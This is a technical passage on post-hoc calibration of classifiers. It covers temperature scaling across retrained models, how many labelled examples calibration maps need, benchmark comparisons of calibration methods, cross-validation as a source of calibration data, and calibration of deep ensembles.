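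None of these numbers measures how much the best temperature varies, because ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction. Suppose two runs are both right 80 percent of the time on a two-class task, but one has a confidence of 0.85 and the other 0.75. Both have an ECE of 5 points, so the spread of raw ECE is zero. Yet the first needs a temperature of 1.25 and the second needs 0.79. Applying the first run's temperature to the second lowers its confidence to 0.71 and increases its error from 5 points to 9. A large spread in ECE does suggest that the runs need different corrections, but they may also need different corrections when the spread is small.

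Researchers have seldom measured the spread of the fitted temperature itself. Wang and colleagues give the average over five runs and, for CIFAR-10, the value from one of them:

| Training loss (CIFAR-10) | Temperature in one run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.58 | 2.51 |
| Label smoothing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| L1 penalty | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Focal loss | 0.78 | 0.76 |

For cross-entropy, the other four runs must have averaged about 2.49. In a two-class case with a raw confidence of 0.99, a temperature of 2.58 gives 0.856 and one of 2.49 gives 0.864. This difference of less than one percentage point is far smaller than the error from mixing up the temperatures for two training losses. It suggests that a temperature can carry over between runs of a stable recipe with plenty of data. But the comparison covers one dataset and sets only one run per loss against an average,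 and some of the averaged runs may differ more.

The missing experiment would simply be to train ten copies of a network with different seeds, fit a temperature to each on the same calibration set, and apply every temperature to every copy. The resulting ten-by-ten table of log losses would show how much worse each copy does with another copy's temperature than with its own. Few-shot and fine-tuned models should be tested first, since their raw ECE varies most.

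### Whether a retrained model needs a new fit

The old temperature needs checking after a change of training loss, regularisation, architecture or stopping point. The CIFAR-10 and 20 Newsgroups results show that changing the loss alone can alter the best temperature by a factor of three or more. The temperature also needs checking after fine-tuning, because the copies of Llama and Mistral differed so much even under identical settings. There is some reason to expect the old value to remain close only when the same recipe is repeated with a large training set, and that expectation rests on very little data.

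There is little reason to reuse an old temperature after retraining a model if the labelled calibration set is still available, because refitting is quick. The labels don't depend on the model, so the new model only has to process the same examples once to produce new logits. Jin and colleagues put the time for temperature scaling on a language model with 7 to 8 billion parameters at under a minute on a single graphics processor, compared with about two hours for their own fine-tuning method.

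The old calibration set can be reused to fit a temperature for a new model only if its examples stayed out of that model's training data. When teams retrain, they often add all the labelled data they have, including the old calibration set. The new model will then classify these examples better than fresh ones, so the fitted temperature will be too low.

The problem is harder when a supplier replaces a model and the user has kept the temperature but not the labelled examples. The user needs new labels, at least enough to compare the log loss under the old temperature, a newly fitted temperature and no correction. It also makes sense to check whether temperature scaling is still a suitable form of correction, because after a switch from cross-entropy to label smoothing, even the best new temperature may leave a calibration error of two or three points that histogram binning would mostly remove.

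## How much held-out data the fit needs

The number of labelled examples needed to refit a calibration map depends mainly on the kind of map. A few hundred may be enough to fit a single temperature but are far too few for a map with thousands of parameters. A small calibration set adds sampling error, which is the difference ĉ − c̄ between the fitted map ĉ and the best map c̄ in the same family.

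### Sampling error in bins and in parametric maps

Histogram binning estimates the accuracy in each bin from that bin's examples alone. If a bin holds n examples and its true accuracy is p, the observed accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). With 100 examples and 90 percent accuracy, this is √(0.09 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point requires 900 examples, so ten such bins require 9,000.

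A parametric map pools all the examples. Suppose the family has d parameters and contains the true calibration map. Near its minimum, the expected log loss is roughly quadratic in the parameters, with some curvature matrix I. By standard large-sample theory, the fitted parameters scatter around the best ones with covariance I⁻¹ / n, so the average extra loss on new data is

½ · trace(I · I⁻¹ / n) = d / (2n)

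The curvature cancels, and only the number of parameters and the number of examples remain. For a problem with 100 classes, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration examples | Temperature scaling (1 parameter) | Vector scaling (200) | Matrix scaling (10,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | fewer examples than parameters |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | fewer examples than parameters |
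| 50,000 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The approximation holds only when n is much larger than d. When there are fewer examples than parameters, as in the 2017 CIFAR-100 experiment with matrix scaling, the fit can match chance patterns in the calibration set almost perfectly, and there is no similarly simple bound on how much it can hurt performance on new data.

One can also use the formula to choose between a simple family and a richer one. Going from temperature scaling to vector scaling with 100 classes adds 199 parameters. With 5,000 examples, the log loss of the best vector-scaling map must be at least 0.02 lower than that of the best temperature to make up for the extra parameters. With 1,000 examples, it must be about 0.1 lower.

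### How precisely the data determine a temperature

The variance of a fitted temperature follows from the curvature of the log loss. It is easier to work with α = 1/T. With two classes, the corrected probability is q = σ(αz), and the log loss of one example has these derivatives with respect to α:

first derivative: (q − y) · z

second derivative: z² · q(1 − q)

The second derivative is never negative, so the loss is convex in α. Berta and colleagues use this in *CalArena* to find the best value by repeatedly halving an interval. If the corrected probabilities are accurate, the variance of the fitted α is approximately 1 / (n · E[z² q(1 − q)]). For small errors, T has the same relative error as α. With u = αz for the corrected logit, this gives

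SE(T) / T ≈ 1 / √(n · E[u² q(1 − q)])

With more than two classes, the variance of the logits under the corrected probabilities takes the place of z² q(1 − q).

The product u² q(1 − q) measures how much information one example provides about the temperature. It is zero at a probability of 0.5, which no temperature can change. It peaks at 0.44 when the corrected confidence is about 0.92, and falls to 0.05 at 0.999, where mistakes are too rare to provide much information. In the best case, with every corrected confidence near 0.92, 250 examples leave a relative standard error of 9.5 percent in the temperature, and 5,000 leave 2.1 percent. If almost all corrected confidences are near 0.999, the errors rise to 29 and 6.5 percent. Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty in medicine, where sample-size rules for risk models consider the number of events as well as the number of patients.

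However, a poorly estimated temperature doesn't necessarily do much harm. The expected extra log loss is 1 / (2n) in both cases, because the temperature is hard to estimate only when changing it has little effect on the loss.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured part of this variance in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and fitted a temperature for a 50-layer residual network on half of the images. When they drew one human label per image at random, the temperature averaged 3.174 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.041, or 1.3 percent. With 200 draws per image, the standard deviation was 0.003. All runs used the same images, so a new sample of images would add more variation.

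The n in these formulas counts independent examples. Segmentation models classify every pixel of an image, and *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach of treating pixels as separate calibration samples. But errors in neighbouring pixels tend to occur together. If an image has m pixels and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, the image counts as only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent examples. With 10,000 pixels and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 99. Twenty such images would provide about 2,000 independent examples, although they contain 200,000 labelled pixels.

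### What happened in 1,791 experiments

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues examined these trade-offs using stored predictions from 1,791 pairs of model and dataset. Most pairs come from tabular data, and only 41 come from computer vision. One tabular collection, TabRepo, covers eight classical models and simple neural networks, including logistic regression and boosted trees. Another, TabArena, covers 11 newer and stronger models. For each pair, the researchers fitted every applicable calibration method on the validation predictions and evaluated it on the test predictions.

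Their main measure is post-hoc improvement, the average test loss before correction minus the average after it. They mostly use the Brier score, because the log loss becomes infinite if a map gives the true class a probability of zero. Post-hoc improvement increases with the calibration error a map removes and decreases with any refinement the map loses.

They also computed win rates. A method's win rate on one experiment is the share of competing methods it beats, and they averaged these shares over all experiments in a benchmark. The uncorrected model was one of the methods compared.

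| Benchmark | Experiments | Win rate of the uncorrected model | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | 832 | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Vision, two classes | 13 | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Classical tabular models, more classes | 520 | below 0.5 | almost 0.7 |
| Vision, more classes | 20 | below 0.2 | almost 0.95 |

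On two-class problems with classical tabular models, leaving the model uncorrected was about as good as picking a correction at random. The best method, a logistic map with an added quadratic term, lowered the Brier score by an average of only 0.0036, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.0039, which includes zero. On the two-class vision tasks, the largest average reduction was 0.035. The tabular gains were probably small because the models had little calibration error to begin with, so sampling error could cancel most of the benefit.

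Vision models do not always need much correction either. Berta and colleagues treated ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, separately. On that dataset, the uncorrected models ranked sixth of ten by average Brier score, ahead of all four methods based on binning or isotonic regression.

### Bins, steps and probabilities of exactly zero

Binning methods often made the Brier score worse. On the classical two-class tasks, histogram binning with ten equally filled bins raised it by 0.0044 on average, the worst result of all 20 entries. Isotonic regression lowered it by 0.0023, and a variant that avoids most ties by joining the centres of the steps with straight lines lowered it by 0.0030. On the two-class vision tasks, where there was more error to remove, histogram binning with equally filled bins lowered the score by 0.026.

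The most extreme failure occurred on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 73.7 percentage points while ECE improved by 2.8 points. Sample size had little to do with it. For problems with many classes, Berta and colleagues fitted a separate two-class map for each class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, each accounts for one image in 1,000. With ten equally filled bins, the highest bin holds a tenth of all images, so even if it contains every image of a class, that class makes up only 1 percent of the bin. No class can then get more than about 1 percent before rescaling, and many classes tie for first place.

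Small samples cause a different problem in isotonic regression. If the 20 highest-scoring calibration examples are all positive, the fit sets its top step to exactly 1, even though this would happen one time in 20 if the true rate were only 86 percent. A single negative case on that step then makes the log loss infinite, or very large if the software keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. This explains why isotonic regression improved the average Brier score on the classical two-class tasks but raised the average log loss by 0.16.

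Venn–Abers calibration makes such extreme probabilities less extreme. It fits isotonic regression twice, with the new case added to the calibration set first as a negative and then as a positive, and combines the resulting probabilities p₀ and p₁ as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). In the example with 20 positives, a new case with the highest score gets p₀ = 20/21 and p₁ = 1, so the combined probability is about 0.95 instead of 1.

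### When a correction costs training data

The *CalArena* models had the same training data with and without correction. In practice, the labeled data for calibration may have to come out of the training set. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, account for this loss of training data. They trained 21 kinds of classifier on two-class tasks from TabArena and tested them with five-fold cross-validation. For each corrected version, they held back part of the training data to fit one of five calibration methods.

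Venn–Abers reduced log loss by 14.2 percent on average, and beta calibration, a logistic map with three parameters, reduced it by 13.7 percent. But beta calibration improved log loss in only 67.1 percent of cases, Venn–Abers in 63.2 percent and Platt scaling in 49.8 percent. On average, isotonic regression slightly increased log loss but reduced the Brier score by 3.7 percent, the same contrast as in *CalArena*.

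Correction helped weak models most clearly. It generally improved linear discriminant analysis, for example, but harmed CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree method. CatBoost and two other leading models, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine, ranked higher by log loss without any correction. Manokhin and Grønhaug say they cannot separate the harm caused by the calibration map from the harm caused by training on fewer examples.

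Both studies suggest that a strong tabular model may not need post-hoc calibration, and their results differ partly because of how they were designed. *CalArena* measures only the effect of the calibration map on a finished model. Manokhin and Grønhaug's study is closer to the situation of a developer with a fixed number of labels, who must take some away from training to use for calibration unless cross-validation can supply the calibration data.

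The comparison also depends on the implementation of each method. *CalArena* includes two versions of Platt scaling, one applied to logits and the other to probabilities. On the TabArena two-class tasks, the logit version lowered the Brier score by 0.0025, compared with 0.0005 for the probability version. A poor result for Platt scaling may therefore be partly due to the choice of input.

### Flexible maps need restraint

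*CalArena* directly compares maps with very different numbers of parameters on problems with more than two classes. The table gives the average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100, so negative numbers mean the correction made the predictions worse.

| Method | Parameters for K classes | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 |
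| Vector scaling | 2K | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 |
| Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Structured matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 |

Berta and colleagues conclude from the win rates that matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improve on temperature scaling. By average Brier score, both do worse than temperature scaling on the classical tabular and vision tasks. Matrix scaling also reduced accuracy on the vision tasks by 4.4 points, and its result there varied widely between experiments, with a 95 percent interval of ±10.41.

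Structured matrix scaling, the best multiclass method on average, differs from matrix scaling only in its penalties. It penalises the offsets, the diagonal of the matrix and the off-diagonal entries separately, and sets the strength of each penalty according to the number of calibration examples and classes. Dirichlet calibration also penalises offsets and off-diagonal entries, but Berta and colleagues consider its penalties less well adapted to the problem. All three methods use the same family of maps, so their results must differ because of how they estimate the parameters. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much data a penalised fit needs, and d / (2n) applies only to fits without penalties.

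On tabular datasets with three classes, structured matrix scaling lost more often than it won against a smooth curve fitted to each class separately. Its advantage appeared only as datasets with four or more classes were added to the comparison. On ImageNet it would need about a million parameters, which made it too slow to include. Vector scaling, with 2,000 parameters, increased log loss on ImageNet by 0.04, while temperature scaling reduced it by the same amount.

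Other constraints can also reduce overfitting. Berta and colleagues used CatBoost as a calibration map and found that limiting the trees to a depth of three improved its results on the classical two-class tasks. Forcing the corrected probability to rise with the raw one improved them again.

The arbitrary offset of the logits is a less obvious source of overfitting. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but vector scaling multiplies each logit by its own factor, so its output can change. Kirscher and colleagues show that the offset varies from pixel to pixel in real segmentation models, and that versions of the standard calibration maps that ignore it usually calibrate better. On ImageNet, vector scaling on raw logits never improved on the uncorrected model. After Berta and colleagues removed the offset by subtracting the logarithm of the summed exponentials,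 which requires no extra labels, vector scaling performed about as well as it did on probabilities.

In segmentation, a calibration map that changes predicted classes can move the outline of a tumour, for example. Kirscher and colleagues prevent this by requiring the map to preserve the top class or the whole ranking of classes. Temperature scaling is the only linear map that meets this condition, so they constructed maps whose parameters depend on the predicted class.

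### Two sample-size curves

*CalArena*'s averages combine results from calibration sets of different sizes. Refitting the same map on smaller and smaller subsets shows the effect of size itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, using a Swin-Tiny image transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They used 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, and drew five random calibration subsets of each size. They tested temperature scaling and two maps that take two inputs per image instead of one.

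| Method | ECE with 250 examples | ECE with 5,000 examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0244 | 0.0106 | 2.3 |
| MEC, which uses only the logits | 0.0353 | 0.0103 | 3.4 |
| AR-CondCal, which also uses a signal from inside the network | 0.0342 | 0.0114 | 3.0 |

With 5,000 examples the three methods were practically equal, but with 250, temperature scaling was about one percentage point better. The uncorrected network was underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.15, and a temperature fitted on 250 images removed more than 80 percent of that error.

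Sampling error can account for the rise from 0.0106 to 0.0244. Networks of this design classified about 90 percent of test images correctly, so the accuracy on a random sample of 250 images has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 5,000 images. If a calibration set happens to be too easy or too hard by this much, the corrected confidence shifts by a similar amount. The experiment covers only one trained network, so the exact ratios may not hold for others.

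Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, fitted several maps to a ViT-B/32 image transformer on ImageNet using calibration sets of different sizes. All methods performed poorly with the smallest sets, but temperature scaling soon stopped improving as the sets grew. In the main comparison, it reduced ECE from 6.39 to 3.93 percent, while a spline map reduced it to 0.81 percent. Their method, SMART, which chooses a temperature for each image from the gap between its two highest logits, reduced it to 0.71 percent.

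The remaining error of almost 4 percent must therefore come mostly from the family of maps, the difference c̄ − c. This error also hides sampling error. For example, if the best temperature leaves half of the cases 4 points overconfident and the other half 4 points underconfident, and sampling error then raises every confidence by one point, the gaps become 5 and 3 points and the ECE is still 4. On the Swin-Tiny network, the best temperature left an error of only about one point, so a shift of one or two points was clearly visible.

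The two curves are therefore compatible. The Swin-Tiny curve also levelled off, but at a much lower error. Its ECE after temperature scaling changed by less than 0.0001 between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. SMART, whose map has 49 parameters, continued to improve over the whole range of sizes on ImageNet. Guo, Tao and colleagues describe it as effective with as few as 50 examples, which is hard to reconcile with their observation that every method performed poorly at the smallest sizes.

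Before paying for more labels, a developer can run the same test by fitting the map on half of the calibration set, then on all of it, and comparing the log loss on separate data. If the full set gives a lower loss, more labels should help. If the two losses are about the same but a clear calibration error remains, the map probably has the wrong shape.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

Estimates such as d / (2n) assume that the family contains the true map. Binning allows guarantees without this assumption. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free Calibration Guarantees for Histogram Binning without Sample Splitting*, consider n examples in B equally filled bins. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every bin is at most

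√( ln(2B / δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

apart from a negligible term for breaking ties. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The bound applies even when the same examples determine both the edges of the bins and the frequencies inside them. For ten bins and 90 percent certainty, it is 16 points with 1,000 examples and 5 points with 10,000. Getting it down to 2 points takes about 66,000 examples. These numbers are much larger than the standard errors above because the bound has to hold for all ten bins at once and for every possible distribution.

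*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) combines binning with a parametric map to reduce the data needed. Its scaling-binning method first fits a map such as Platt scaling, then sorts the map's outputs into bins and replaces each output with its bin's average. These averages are much less noisy than the averages of 0-or-1 labels used in histogram binning. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, histogram binning with B bins needs B / ε² examples to reach an error of ε, whereas scaling-binning needs 1 / ε² + B. With ten bins and ε = 0.02, these formulas give 25,000 and 2,510. The guarantee is relative to the best map in the parametric family, so a badly chosen family still leaves an error.

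Such guarantees cover only calibration error, and a binned map can lose refinement. On the classical two-class tasks in *CalArena*, scaling-binning reduced ECE by 2.3 points but raised the Brier score by 0.0032, placing it second to last. Users who need a provable bound on calibration error may accept this loss. For most other purposes, the *CalArena* results favour a smooth map.

### Measuring the benefit on a small test set

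The test set also has to be large enough. ECE tends to understate the benefit of a correction on small test sets, because random gaps between confidence and accuracy add most to the measured error of a model that is well calibrated. Suppose a model is 5 points too confident in each of ten equally filled bins, its accuracy in each bin is close to 80 percent, and a correction removes the error completely. The expected measurements, in percentage points, are:

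| Test examples | ECE before | ECE after | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

With 500 examples, a perfect correction appears to remove barely a quarter of the error.

ECE can also overstate the benefit of a smooth map, because confidences left too high at one end of a bin and too low at the other cancel in the bin's average. More bins reduce this cancellation but make the estimate noisier. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound on the expected squared error of the ECE estimate that grows with M/N + 1/M² for M bins and N test examples. The bound is lowest when M grows with the cube root of N. The typical error then falls with the cube root of N, so halving it takes eight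 times as much test data.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) shows that common estimators of calibration error are biased and proposes measuring improvement from recalibration by the change in a proper score. *CalArena*'s measure is based on the same reasoning. An average difference in Brier score is unbiased at any test-set size, and halving its standard error takes four times as much data.

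The measured change in Brier score can still be noisy. In the earlier example of a model with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 81 percent, a temperature of 2 lowers the expected Brier score by 0.020. It worsens the score by 0.034 on each correct prediction and improves it by 0.246 on each wrong one, so the change has a standard deviation of 0.11. With 100 test cases, the standard error is 0.011, and about 1 in 27 test sets would make this helpful correction look harmful. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0035, and such a mistake is very unlikely.

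Testing a map on the examples used to fit it makes it look better than it is. Under the same assumptions as before, the fitted map's log loss is on average d / (2n) lower than the best map's on the calibration set and d / (2n) higher on new data. The gap between the two is d / n, which is 0.04 for vector scaling with 100 classes and 5,000 examples.

### Errors that more labels leave in place

A larger calibration set reduces variance, so it can fix overfitting in vector scaling or make a temperature estimate more precise. It cannot enable temperature scaling to make corrections that require a more flexible map, as the ImageNet curve showed. It also cannot correct for labels that measure the wrong thing.

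The CIFAR-10H experiment is an example of mislabelled uncertainty. Tao, Luo and colleagues first fitted the temperature in the usual way, to the label that most people chose for each image, and got 2.03. A randomly chosen person often disagrees with the majority on a blurred image, and the corrected network had an ECE of 4.29 percent against labels from randomly chosen people. Fitting to one random person's label per image gave a temperature of about 3.17 and an ECE of 1.53 percent. The two temperatures differ by 28 times the standard deviation between runs, so collecting more majority labels would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible map, did not help either, and left an ECE of 4.46 percent when fitted to the majority labels.

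Adding more old data does not remove the error caused by distribution shift. Suppose a model's success rate at one score rises from 81 percent last year to 97 percent now. Even a million of last year's labels would leave the correction 16 points too low, while a hundred labels from this year would estimate the current rate with a standard error of 1.7 points. Old data are preferable only when the shift is smaller than the sampling error of the new data, which is about 3 points for 100 labels at 90 percent accuracy.

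## Cross-validation as a source of calibration data

The training set usually has far more labels than the calibration set, but it is a poor place to fit the calibration map because a model is more accurate on examples it has trained on than on new ones. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.95 on many cases, and is right on 99 percent of those in the training set but only 90 percent of new ones. Fitting on the training set gives a temperature of 0.64, which raises the confidence to 0.99. New cases need a temperature of 1.34, which lowers it to 0.90.

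*Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) introduced the method now called Platt scaling for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw score is an unbounded number. Training places many examples at a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new examples do not follow this pattern, so calibration needs scores for examples the model was not trained on. Platt described three ways to get them. One is to train a separate model for every example, using all the others, but this takes a lot of computation. Another is to keep 30 percent of the data out of training. The third is three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the data and scores the remaining third, in all three combinations.

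Platt also softened the labels to avoid overfitting. As Lin, Lin and Weng explain in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, a positive example counts as (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) instead of 1, where N₊ is the number of positives. With 20 positives the label is 0.95, which prevents extreme fits. With 5,000 it is 0.9998, so softening does almost nothing to correct a map fitted on a large training set.

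### Five folds of 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled examples. Holding out 20 percent leaves 8,000 for training and gives 2,000 for calibration. Five-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same labels:

1. Split the examples at random into five folds of 2,000.
2. Train a model on four of the folds, which hold 8,000 examples.
3. Run this model over the remaining fold and record its 2,000 scores.
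4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been the remaining one once.

The developer now has 10,000 out-of-fold predictions, each from a model that did not train on that example. For a bin with a tenth of the cases and 90 percent accuracy, the standard error of the observed accuracy falls from 2.1 percentage points to 0.9.

However, these predictions come from five different models. The scikit-learn software library's user guide, *Probability calibration*, describes two ways to use them. The averaged version keeps all five models, fits a separate map for each on its own 2,000 predictions, and averages the five corrected probabilities for every new case. The pooled version fits one map on all 10,000 predictions and applies it to the predictions of a new model trained on the full dataset.

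| | Averaged version | Pooled version |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration maps | five, from 2,000 predictions each | one, from 10,000 predictions |
| Models in use | five, trained on 8,000 examples each | one, trained on 10,000 examples |
| Models to train | five | six |
| What no held-out label has tested | the average of the five | the map on the retrained model |

The reference page for scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*, which does this, lists the averaged version with five folds as the default for a model that still has to be trained. The user guide gives reduced computation as the main advantage of the pooled version and says that it trains only one classifier, but this omits the models trained for each of the five folds. The saving comes after training, because only one model has to be stored and run.

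### The pooled map has to transfer between training runs

In the pooled version, the developer fits the map on one set of models and uses it on another. Let c₁ … c₅ be the true calibration maps of the five fold models. The pooled predictions estimate a mixture of them:

c_pool(p) = Σₖ wₖ(p) · cₖ(p)

Here wₖ(p) is the fraction of pooled predictions with score p that come from model k. The retrained model has its own true map c, and the correction is right only if c_pool equals c.

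The retrained model may differ from the fold models partly because it has seen a quarter more data. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.95, the fold models are right 88 percent of the time and the retrained model 90 percent. The pooled temperature is then 1.48, which lowers the retrained model's confidence to 0.88, 2 points below its accuracy. Using more folds makes the training sets more alike. With 20 folds, each fold model trains on 9,500 examples, but the developer has to train 21 models, including the final one.

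The other reason is chance variation between training runs, which was large for some of the fine-tuned language models discussed earlier. The developer can check for it by fitting a temperature to each fold model and comparing the five values. With 2,000 examples per fold, sampling error alone gives each temperature a relative standard error of about 3 percent if most corrected confidences are near 0.92, and about 10 percent if they are near 0.999. A much larger spread means the runs need different maps, so a pooled map would be a poor choice for the retrained model. The developer can also apply each fold's temperature to the other four models and see how much their log loss rises. Both checks take almost no extra compute once the fold models exist.

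### Individual and joint temperatures in deep ensembles

The averaged version avoids this kind of transfer because each map is used only with the model it was fitted for. According to the scikit-learn guide, the average should be well calibrated and slightly more accurate than the pooled version's single model. Experiments with deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several neural networks, cast doubt on the claim about calibration.

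Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared two ways of applying temperature scaling to an ensemble whose members had the same architecture but different random seeds. With individual scaling, each member gets the temperature that minimises its own log loss. With joint scaling, all members share one temperature, chosen to minimise the log loss of the averaged prediction.

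The experiments used four tasks: CIFAR-10 (photographs), NCI1 (4,110 graphs in two classes), Covertype (tabular data on forest types) and AG News (short news texts in four classes). The table shows ECE in percent when all members shared a holdout of 2 percent of the training data.

| Task and ensemble size | Holdout examples | Members, raw | Members, individual scaling | Ensemble, raw | Ensemble, individual scaling | Ensemble, joint scaling |
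|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| NCI1, 4 | 66 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Covertype, 8 | 9,300 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AG News, 8 | 2,400 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The conflict is clearest on AG News, where individual scaling more than halved the members' ECE but nearly doubled the ensemble's. The members' average log loss fell from 0.321 to 0.288, while the ensemble's rose from 0.234 to 0.239. On CIFAR-10, joint scaling improved the ensemble's ECE but raised the members' from 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

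Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend always using joint scaling, and their results support choosing it over the other method. The results give less support for scaling an ensemble at all. On NCI1, both methods made ECE worse, even with a holdout of 329 graphs. They list AG News among the tasks on which joint scaling improved calibration, but with a shared holdout it lowered the ensemble's ECE at only one of eight holdout sizes, and by just 0.2 points.

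### Why averaging calibrated models lowers confidence too much

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from two models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, which is positive half of the time. Each model gives a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, is perfectly calibrated, and makes its mistakes independently of the other. When both give 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but the outcome is positive in 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent, of these cases, because two independent signals are stronger evidence than one. When the models disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The ensemble is underconfident by 14 points whenever the models agree.

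For two classes, one can work out the size of this effect in general. Let p̄ be the average of the members' probabilities for a case, and V the mean squared distance between the members' probabilities and p̄, taken over all members and cases. Averaging has two effects:

- The ensemble's Brier score is lower than the members' mean Brier score by V.
- The Brier score that the ensemble's probabilities imply, E[p̄(1 − p̄)], is higher than the members' mean implied score by V.

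If the members are calibrated, their actual and implied Brier scores are equal. The ensemble's actual score is therefore 2V better than its implied score, so the ensemble is underconfident overall unless its members always agree. In the example, V is 0.029, the implied score is 0.189, and the actual score is 0.131.

This also explains why uncorrected ensembles can be well calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence, which partly cancels the error. Scaling each network individually removes the overconfidence beforehand, so averaging then makes the ensemble underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite Wu and Gales (2021), who found that an ensemble of individually calibrated models can be underconfident. The scikit-learn guide quotes a similar explanation for random forests, which average many decision trees. If the right probability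 is 0, the average can reach it only if every tree predicts 0, and any noise in the trees' predictions raises the average.

The averaged version of k-fold calibration can be underconfident for the same reason, because it also corrects each model separately before averaging. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the models disagree. Any two of the five fold models share 6,000 of their 8,000 training examples, so simple linear models will usually give almost the same probabilities, and V will be close to zero. Neural networks also differ in their random starting weights, which can make V much larger. A developer can measure V on unlabelled data to estimate the problem before collecting more labels.

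The out-of-fold predictions cannot be used to correct the averaged model's miscalibration, because each of the 10,000 examples was used to train four of the five models and no unseen labels remain for testing the average. A developer can instead set aside a small holdout that none of the models trains on, and use it to fit one more temperature to the averaged probabilities. In a single-seed comparison, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that scaling after averaging worked about as well as joint scaling before averaging. Scaling after averaging also has the advantage that it never changes the predicted class.

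### The size and overlap of the holdouts

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also varied the size of the holdout, from 0.1 to 20 percent of the training data, or 1 to 50 percent for the small NCI1 dataset. On CIFAR-10, increasing the shared holdout from 2 to 20 percent raised the unscaled ensemble's classification error from 4.1 to 4.65 percent. ECE after joint scaling was 0.6 percent at both sizes, so the extra 9,000 calibration images did not visibly improve calibration.

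Very small holdouts failed differently. With 50 images, joint scaling raised the ensemble's average log loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.129 to 0.544, with a standard error of 0.396 over ten runs. Such a large standard error suggests that one or a few runs went badly wrong. An ensemble with an error of 4.1 percent classifies 50 random images all correctly about one time in eight, and when it does, fitting drives the temperature towards zero. On NCI1 with a 1 percent holdout, or about 33 graphs, individual scaling raised the members' average classification error from 20 to 32 percent. No positive temperature can change a single model's predicted class, so the fitting procedure must have broken down in some runs.

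Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend a shared holdout of 1 to 5 percent. The number of examples matters more than the percentage, since 1 percent is 500 images on CIFAR-10 but only 33 graphs on NCI1.

They also tested overlapping holdouts as a compromise between a shared holdout and the separate ones of k-fold cross-validation. Each ensemble member shares half of its holdout with one neighbouring member and the other half with another. Every label is then used to train some of the members, and each pair of neighbours has common held-out data on which to evaluate their average. This helped most when the holdout was large. When half of the NCI1 training data were held out, the ensemble's error was 18.9 percent with overlapping holdouts and 20.8 percent with a shared one.

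A temperature fitted on pairs of members may be too high for the whole ensemble, because two members usually cancel less of each other's overconfidence than eight do. The AG News results fit this explanation. With a 2 percent holdout, joint scaling gave the eight-member ensemble an ECE of 2.7 percent when the holdouts overlapped and the temperature was fitted on pairs, and 2.1 percent when all members shared one holdout. The individual members had an ECE of 2.3 percent with the pairwise temperature and 3.7 percent with the shared-holdout temperature, which suggests that the pairwise temperature suited single models better.

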